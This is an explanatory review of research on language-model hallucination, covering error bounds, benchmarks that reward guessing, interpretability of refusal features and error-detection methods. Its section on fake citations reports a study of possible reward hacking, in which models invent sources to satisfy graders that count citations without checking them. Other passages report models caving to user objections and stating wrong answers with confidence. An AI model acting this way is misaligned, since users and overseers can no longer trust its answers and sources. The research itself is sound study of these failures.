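The model rates some statements above the cut-off, and δ is the difference between those statements' share of the model's output and their share of the training text. If a model always answers "I don't know" to the birthday question, but the training text always gives a date, then that answer is all of the model's output and none of the text, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. This model makes no errors, but it predicts the text very badly.

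Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave its favoured statements 70% of its probability when they make up 60% of the text, scaling down those probabilities would improve its predictions. Pretraining keeps adjusting the model until no such easy improvements remain. The theorem therefore applies most strongly to models that have only been pretrained. It covers only the probabilities a model gives to whole statements, so it leaves open whether the network's internal activity better indicates what the model does not know.

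### Facts that appear only once

A model has to learn each person's birthday from its training data, because nothing else about the person predicts it. To estimate how many such facts a model lacks, Kalai and colleagues use a method from the mathematician Alan Turing, which takes the share of items seen exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species she has seen, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

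For a language model, the items are training examples that answer a question. If 20% of them are one-off facts, then about 20% of new examples from the same source would answer questions that the training data never answered. With s for the share of one-off facts and N for the number of training examples, the bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound holds with at least 99% probability. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unrepresentative sample.

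With 100 million training examples, 20% one-off facts and 364 wrong birthdays per person, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore err at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that errs at most 20.1% of the time in this case, so the bound cannot be much higher. The bound weakens quickly with less data. With one million examples it falls to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it is below zero, so it rules out no error rate.

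The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that no training method can beat guessing when the answer never appears in the training data, because the result is the same whether the true date is picked at random before or after training. The calibrated method memorises every answer in the data, including those that appear once. For any other person, it picks a random date as often as the text would contain a date instead of "I don't know".

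The errors in the proof therefore concern facts missing from the training data, and the proof uses facts that appear only once just to estimate the number of these errors. Real models probably also forget some facts that they saw once, which would add errors. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training data would not be enough to solve the problem, because a calibrated model would use the phrase about as often as it appears in the text, but not necessarily when the model doesn't know the answer.

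In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of one-off facts. They then deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This is consistent with the theorem, because a larger δ lowers the bound. It is harder to say how well the linear relationship holds for a commercial model, because its training data are vast and its facts are rarely as random as birthdays.

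### Patterns that a model represents badly

Models also fail when they aren't missing any facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model without step-by-step reasoning, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. Counting letters is simple, but the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out one letter at a time and counted one D.

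The trigram model, an older kind of language model, is a simple example of the problem. It predicts each word from the two words before it. For both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of". It can't distinguish the case that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time on this pair, however much text it was trained on.

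References to books and articles may belong here too. Authors, libraries and other writers repeat a published title many times, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, and the bound predicts few errors. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is a reasonable guess, but they do not test it, and the titles of obscure papers may well appear only once.

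A missing fact and a badly represented pattern are different kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. A search engine can supply a missing birthday, and spelling out a word can help a model count its letters, but neither remedy helps much with the other failure. The two are harder to tell apart from the model's answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates, much as it gave different wrong counts of the letter D.

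Hallucinations and ordinary errors both occur on each side of this division. The same inequality covers an invented birthday, a miscount and a spelling mistake, which supports the view that hallucination needs no special mechanism. But this lower bound explains only why a pretrained model must make some errors, not why a chatbot still states them with confidence after much further training.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

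Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and colleagues, said in a talk that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. They argue that it hasn't because developers choose and improve models using tests that reward guessing.

Suppose a model is 40% sure of an answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing has an expected score of 0.4 and abstaining scores 0. Under this rule, even a random guess at someone's birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses one point, the expected score for guessing is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model does better to abstain. With a penalty of L points, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point,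 75% for three and 90% for nine.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the one that guesses more. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. The two models apparently had similar factual knowledge, but o4-mini was far more inclined to guess.

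None of this measures how much of a model's guessing comes from benchmarks. Developers can reward abstention in training regardless of how leaderboards score it. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate of false answers on AA-Omniscience suggests that at least one developer has found a way to discourage guessing.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions should state how the grader will score answers, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four models. They also gave each model a simple way to reduce hallucination, which was to answer each question twice and abstain if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

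Each cell below gives the average score without this consistency check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring unstated | One-point penalty, scoring unstated | Accuracy, scoring stated | One-point penalty, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
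| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the scoring was not stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy, although it removed many errors. GPT-5's scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its accuracy fell by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the scoring was stated, the check improved every score in the table.

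Accuracy improved under stated scoring partly because the method changed. The instructions there told the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had it pick the better of its two answers instead. This adjustment is sensible, but it means the check differed slightly between the column where accuracy fell and the one where it rose.

Stating the penalty made models more careful, but not careful enough. Without the consistency check, Grok 4's score under a one-point penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. With stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. Poor incentives can't be the whole explanation, because these models overestimated their chances of being right even when they were told the penalty for an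 error. The experiment also didn't retrain any models, so it cannot show whether models trained on open rubrics would guess less. In ordinary use, people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be.

### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

If graders reward answers that look well sourced but don't check the citations, training could teach a model to invent sources. That would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to capture. Naboulsi (2026) reported a test of this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, having registered the predictions and analysis before querying any model.

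Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, split equally among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third called for well-known sources, a third called for real but obscure ones that other works had cited between 2 and 49 times, and a third had no correct source. Twelve versions of open models answered every question, from three model families at four stages each: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), after training on preferences between answers, and in final form. Each version answered every question with four different prompts: a neutral one, one that asked for at least two citations, one that said admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources.

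The obscure questions were meant to test whether models invent sources because they can't recall any or because training has rewarded them for it. Naboulsi reasoned that a model should behave alike on obscure and unanswerable questions in the first case but not in the second. The registered prediction was that fabrication would rise with post-training, most steeply on the obscure questions.

Fabrication on questions with obscure sources rose from 4.8% of responses after pretraining to 56.7% in the final models, but it rose about as much on questions with well-known sources. With only twelve versions, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi added three more versions, which raised the chance to 83%, and the estimated effect became slightly negative. The test may also have been weaker than it looks, because a model that can't recall an obscure case has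 little information about whether the case exists.

Changing the prompt had a much clearer effect. In post-trained models, asking for citations raised the fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the three original pretrained models, the rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because these models hardly cite anything when asked. A fourth pretrained model, from the Qwen family, behaved like the post-trained ones. Asking for citations produced 28 percentage points more fabrication than asking for a long answer, so length doesn't explain the rise. When the prompt favoured admitting uncertainty, the share of all responses containing a citation fell from 68% to 32%.

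Naboulsi also built a simple model that scored answers using only surface features of their citations, without checking whether the citations existed. It scored the final model's answer above the pretrained model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs with equal numbers of citations, so it was rewarding the number of citations. Developers whose graders count sources without checking them would therefore reward the models that invent the most.

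This is consistent with reward hacking but falls well short of proving it. A model that has learned to follow instructions, and can't look anything up, would also invent sources when someone demands them. The timing is somewhat against reward as the main cause, because most of the rise had already appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers and earns no reward. Preference training added comparatively little. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes with it.

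The exact percentages should also be treated with caution. An automatic judge decided which citations were fake, and it caught 78% of those that Naboulsi had labelled as fabricated. Partway through the study, the judge also became more likely to label citations as fabricated, though this apparently would not distort the main comparisons. The models were open and had 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

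### What post-training does to calibration

Graphs in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less well. The theorem suggests that some loss of calibration, in the sense of δ, is necessary to reduce errors, so this change need not mean that post-training made the model misrepresent its uncertainty. A pretrained model hallucinates because it imitates its training text faithfully, and a model that declines to answer where the text would have given an answer no longer does so.

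The GPT-4 graphs, however, compare the probability of an answer with its chance of being right, and a model can abstain more often without making that match worse. The theorem does not require a model to be 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time. That kind of overconfidence is a side effect that developers could in principle avoid, and instruction tuning has been found to improve the calibration of stated confidence even as it worsens that of token probabilities.

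The content of the example answers may also matter. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on new information could lower its hallucination rate at first and raise it later. One plausible reason is that an example answer containing a fact the model doesn't know teaches it both the fact and the habit of answering without knowledge. If so, the habit could spread to other questions. This might also help explain why fabricated citations rose so sharply after supervised fine-tuning, although Naboulsi's study did not test that.

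The evidence is mixed on whether training models to reason makes them guess more or less, because reasoning affects the two causes of error differently. It helps with badly represented patterns, as DeepSeek-R1's letter counting shows, but it can't recover a fact that was never in the data. A reward that credits right answers without penalising wrong ones also favours guessing during training, just as it does on a test. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are reasoning models, yet o4-mini answered almost everything on SimpleQA and GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions. Across Naboulsi's three model families, the final training stage left the fabrication rate roughly unchanged, and in two of them that stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. How much the reward penalises a wrong answer probably matters more than whether the model reasons.

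### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method can eliminate hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation. They list every model in some collection and every possible question, then define the true answer to question 1 to be different from model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 to be different from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the true answer to question 50 has to differ from the answers of all the first 50 models, and likewise for every other question, then each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

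The proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct output and counts any other output as a hallucination. For any such collection of models, it constructs a possible set of facts that the models get wrong. This is much weaker than showing that they must get the actual facts wrong. Xu and colleagues also give concrete tasks that real models fail, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. The list doubles in length with each extra letter, so any model with realistic limits on its running time fails once n is large enough, but it can fail by stopping early or declining, without saying anything false.

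Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. A system that used a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would be easy to build and would never hallucinate. Xu and colleagues concede that a model which never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that one which answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". For the calculator, that would be a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11. They also accept that their main theorem does not cover models that draw on outside knowledge, which now include any chatbot with web search.

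Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the claim using the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could correct those answers with a lookup table and so solve the problem, which is impossible. The model must therefore be wrong infinitely often. The argument is sound, but it allows the model only two outputs, yes and no. (Their separate proof that diagonalisation gives infinitely many errors contains a slip. It assigns question k to the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model gets only one guaranteed error.)

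Allowing abstention changes the result but does not remove the limit. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a program that may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain", and must always finish. Given a statement in a standard formal theory of arithmetic, the program could search for a proof or disproof, but some statements have neither, and on those the search would never end. The program must therefore sometimes give up, and no rule for when to give up is right every time. As a result, a program that never answers wrongly must abstain on some statements that the theory can prove or disprove. The limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Imamura notes that the theorem does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

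Even infinitely many errors may not matter in practice. A model that fails only on questions more than a million pages long fails on infinitely many questions, but no user will ever type one. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the questions will be. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the method, not computability.

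Enough data may be an enormous amount, because the theorem does not assume that facts follow any pattern. In the worst case, a model would have to see nearly every question that people are likely to ask. The one-off-fact bound describes what happens when the data fall short of that. If nobody has published a fact, more training text will not supply it, and a model can reliably avoid error only by abstaining.

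## What happens inside the network when a model does not know

To abstain when it should, a model needs an internal signal that it lacks the answer. Researchers have found such a signal in several models. By changing it, they can make a model decline a question it would have answered, or invent an answer where it would have declined. But the signal mostly tracks whether the model recognises the subject of the question, and a model can recognise a subject and still get the answer wrong.

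### How researchers find features and test them

The individual neurons that help compute each token's list of numbers are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that each correspond to one recognisable thing, such as basketball or a first name.

One tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express the model's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection. In an invented example, the activity at the word "Jordan" might be five parts "basketball", two parts "surname" and a small remainder. Researchers label each pattern by reading the texts that activate it.

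A feature that is active whenever a model declines to answer might cause the refusal or just accompany it. To test which, researchers change the feature and let the model continue, a method they call steering. If x is the list of numbers at some point in the network and d is the feature's pattern, they replace x with x + αd. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. They also add random patterns for comparison, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model.

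A feature can pass this test even if the model doesn't normally rely on it, just as blocking a car's exhaust will stop the engine even though drivers don't normally stop it that way. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines this distinction.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic give the most detailed account of how a model comes to decline to answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, by building an approximate copy of it out of 30 million features and tracing which features activated or suppressed which others. They then tested the resulting diagrams by changing features in the original model.

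One example is Michael Batkin, a name that Haiku does not recognise. Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". But when a user asked it, as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

In the second case, features related to sport pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant switch on the "can't answer" features, so the model tends to decline by default. "Unknown name" features strengthen this tendency.

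When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

Strengthening the "known answer" features made Haiku invent a sport for Batkin, as this account predicts. The sports it named seemed random and included chess. Weakening the same features in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball". In one failed test, however, switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Most of the changes also had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

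The same mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined. When they strengthened "known answer" features in the Batson question, the "can't answer" features became less active and Haiku hallucinated.

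Haiku apparently responded to a familiar name as if it had the answer. This would also explain why, in the HalluHard study, models declined to answer questions about invented works more often than questions about real but obscure ones. The evidence is narrow, though, because the Karpathy answer is the only spontaneous hallucination the researchers traced in this part of the study. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

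### Recognising names in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features in the middle layers that were active almost only for known subjects, and others that were active almost only for unknown ones. One "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

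They then steered the chat version of the smaller model on 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to nearly 100%. Preventing the network from writing that feature's pattern greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced them slightly. The results for the larger Gemma model and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

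The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained model, before it was taught to decline, yet the features they found controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the model learned to recognise names during pretraining and that post-training linked refusals to that ability. That explanation fits the Batkin example, in which Haiku declined when acting as an assistant but guessed when only continuing text.

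Recognition also affects recall. Some of the network's attention heads copy facts about a subject from its name to the place where the model writes the answer. These heads attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less even to known names.

The model's own reports reflected little of this. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a subject, it favoured "yes" even for unknown subjects, and strengthening the "known" feature increased that tendency. So a model can have an internal sign that a name is unfamiliar and still report knowing it.

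They also looked for signs of error when the model did answer. In an earlier chat version of Gemma, one feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It also responded to phrases in ordinary text, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". Its AUROC was 0.73, which means that for a wrong answer and a right answer picked at random, the feature would be more active before the wrong one 73% of the time. Guessing would identify the wrong one 50% of the time.

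### Are there hallucination neurons?

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for individual neurons instead of patterns in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart using as few neurons as possible. It needed between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. On further trivia questions, these neurons identified hallucinations with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a nonexistent medicine, accuracy reached 97% in the largest Llama model but only 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, where random neurons did better.

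When Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of these neurons by up to three, the models became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. The increase was not always steady, and smaller models changed more. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance, a general tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. If so, inventing an answer and giving in to a user's objection share a cause.

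*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for doubt. This later study repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using only questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. Between two and nine neurons were enough to predict hallucination. In Gemma 3 4B itself, the AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions that people had typed into a search engine.

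Changing the neurons did much less. Switching them off in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. About one percentage point of the drop was therefore specific to the chosen neurons. In the medical model, accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Both effects were statistically significant, though one might have expected switching off hallucination neurons to raise accuracy. The scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, so part of the drop may come from the models refusing more often.

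The classifier could also have picked other neurons. Cavus and colleagues examined 22 of the chosen neurons in Gemma, and the activity of 19 closely tracked that of neurons outside the selection. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The chosen neurons are therefore better understood as a sample of those carrying a widespread signal than as the place where hallucinations start.

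### Wrong with certainty, despite having the answer

The failures so far involve missing facts, but models can also give a wrong answer with high certainty when they are able to produce the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once by greedy sampling and five times with some randomness. They then added a short introduction before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob is taking a hard test where guessing is better than leaving a blank.

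The introductions made the models get some of these questions wrong. The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were more certain than the threshold.

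Any imperfect measure would produce some overlap, so that figure alone does not establish a distinct kind of error. Comparing the two introductions gives more persuasive evidence. Of the high-certainty errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on trivia questions with either introduction, 27% occurred with both. For random samples of the same size drawn from its errors, the overlap was under 4%. The introduction about Bob might lead the model to imitate a mediocre student, but the one about the child gives it no obvious reason to answer badly.

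Instruction tuning made the errors look more certain. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 50% in the pretrained Mistral 7B and at least 90% in the instruction-tuned version. Errors looked at least as certain in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as in the 9-billion-parameter version.

These measures of certainty come from the model's output, so they don't show whether its internal activity signals that an answer may be wrong. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found some evidence that it does. They steered three open models towards correct answers, which should work only if the model contains the answer. Steering corrected up to 22% of errors on questions that the model could otherwise answer, and under 8% of errors where it seemed to lack the knowledge. Probes (small classifiers that take internal activity as input) trained on the high-certainty errors also reduced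 them more than general methods did, though only by 1 to 5 percentage points.

The two kinds of error responded differently to steering, which suggests that failing to use an answer is a different kind of failure from not having one. The evidence is limited because steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected. The way the researchers sorted the errors also helps explain the difference in response, as with Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions.

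### Do internal signals track truth or recall?

Some researchers argue that a model's internal activity reveals whether its answer is true. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the activity at the exact words of the answer and detected errors better than earlier methods had. They concluded that models encode information about truth. They also found that a classifier trained on one kind of task does not carry over well to tasks that need a different skill, which suggests that truth has no single internal sign.

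In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that the classifiers detect recall. When a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is drawing on something it learned, because Obama and Chicago appear together in many texts. It does the same when it gets a fact about him right. (The paper's example of a right answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. He taught there, and the error shows how strong the association is.) When the model writes that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has no such association to draw on.

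To separate the two, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as an associated hallucination, like the answer Chicago for Obama. Otherwise, they classified it as unassociated, like the answer Portland for Johnston. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

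They then tested how well several signals could distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The scores are AUROC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Activity at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
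| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. The number of people who look up the subject on Wikipedia was nearly as good a signal of unassociated errors as the network's own activity, so much of what the classifiers detect may be the subject's obscurity. Because 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, a detector of recall would look like a fairly good detector of truth on a typical mix of questions.

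Training the models to decline gave a similar result. After Cheang and colleagues taught Llama to decline when it would make an unassociated error, it declined 82% of new cases of that type. It also declined 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new cases of that type.

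Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because the researchers sorted the errors by their reliance on the name. Their measurements at the last token are less open to this objection and show the same pattern. Associated errors are still partly detectable, since 0.69 is better than guessing. They made up 14% of all Llama's answers about well-known subjects, compared with 1% for the least-known subjects. A user who asks mostly about famous people and places would therefore see more of the errors that are hardest to detect.

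Two studies from late 2026 also find that a model's internal activity adds little information about whether its answers are correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), using internal activity improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over predictions based on the question's topic and rough difficulty. On obscure questions, it made predictions 2.5 points worse. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal activity to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on one task. On another, it raised AUROC by less than 0.005, partly because the task was easy and predictions from the output information were already nearly perfect.

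Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model has private information about its own errors. They tried to predict whether its answers were correct, using either its own internal activity or that of other models reading the same questions. On standard tests, the model's own activity was no better a predictor than the other models' activity. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which could hide any private information that exists.

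There is also a reason to expect this difference between refusal and truth. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues that the network itself determines whether a model will decline, so its activity must contain that decision at some point. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the network may not represent its correctness. For example, a model that has learned a myth may process it the same way as a fact.

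An invented answer about an unfamiliar person looks different inside the model from a recalled fact, which partly answers the claim that everything a model writes is a hallucination because the process is always the same. A wrong answer that comes from a strong association looks much more like a correct answer than like other hallucinations. The Karpathy case seems to lie between these two, because the features that suppressed Haiku's refusal were active but weaker than for Jordan. Errors on questions that the model can otherwise answer are harder to place, because the evidence that they have an internal sign of their own comes from steering and specialised probes, which had only modest success.

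### How far the results apply to current models

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, or from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is two years old. Most of the questions had short factual answers, and the models answered without searching or reasoning first. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's leading systems. Steering also tended to have less effect in the larger models researchers tried, so a technique that controls refusals in a 2-billion-parameter model may do much less in a far larger one.

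The link between recognition and declining also appears in the behavior of some more recent models, but not all. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well a panel of models recognised names and found that they declined more often for groups of people who were less widely recognised. But some of the models never declined and always wrote a confident biography. The default that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku probably comes from its post-training, and other developers may train it more strongly, less strongly or not at all.

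The difficulty with false associations seems more likely to persist, because it is not limited to small models. A larger model may learn fewer of them, but those it learns should still resemble knowledge internally. Reasoning could help by bringing up a conflicting fact, such as Obama's birth in Honolulu, before the model answers "Chicago". Cheang and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so their results do not show how often that happens.

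## How ungrounded answers are detected

A detector scores each answer, or each claim within an answer, by how likely it is to be wrong, and flags those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms, so researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds and is 0.5 for guessing. Some detectors need only the model's text, while others need its token probabilities or internal activity, which outsiders often can't get for a commercial model.

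### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence in each answer as a percentage and flag the answers with low ones. The percentages don't have to be well calibrated for this to work, as long as they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Another version shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "False" as the score. P(True), a related method, also shows the model a few worked examples and some alternative answers it generated. The weakness of all these methods is that the same model writes the answer and judges it. A model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital will probably also rate "Sydney" as true.

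### Comparing repeated answers

Invented answers tend to change when a question is repeated, so self-consistency checks sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness, and measure how well they agree. In about the simplest possible version, which Kalai and colleagues added to SimpleQA, a model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares one main response with several others. One variant measures how similar the texts are, and another uses a separate language model to judge whether the other responses contradict the main one. Counting shared words alone would be unreliable, because "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" contradict each other but differ by only one word.

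### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, rather than in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made it widely known with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They wanted to detect confabulations, meaning arbitrary wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

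The procedure has three steps. The model answers the question ten times. A language model then sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one meaning. Finally, the software computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The full method weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but a simpler version that just counts the answers works about as well.

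If five of the ten answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and two mean Melbourne, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, and ten that all mean Canberra would give 0.

Ten answers that all mean Sydney would also give a score of 0. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the method does not help with errors that a model makes consistently. Because it uses a limited sample, it can also miss errors that are slightly less consistent. If a model gives "Sydney" 90% of the time, all ten answers will be "Sydney" in about 35% of trials. The method also doesn't show which meaning is right. It gives one score per question, so in the 5–3–2 example, the five correct answers get the same score as the five wrong ones.

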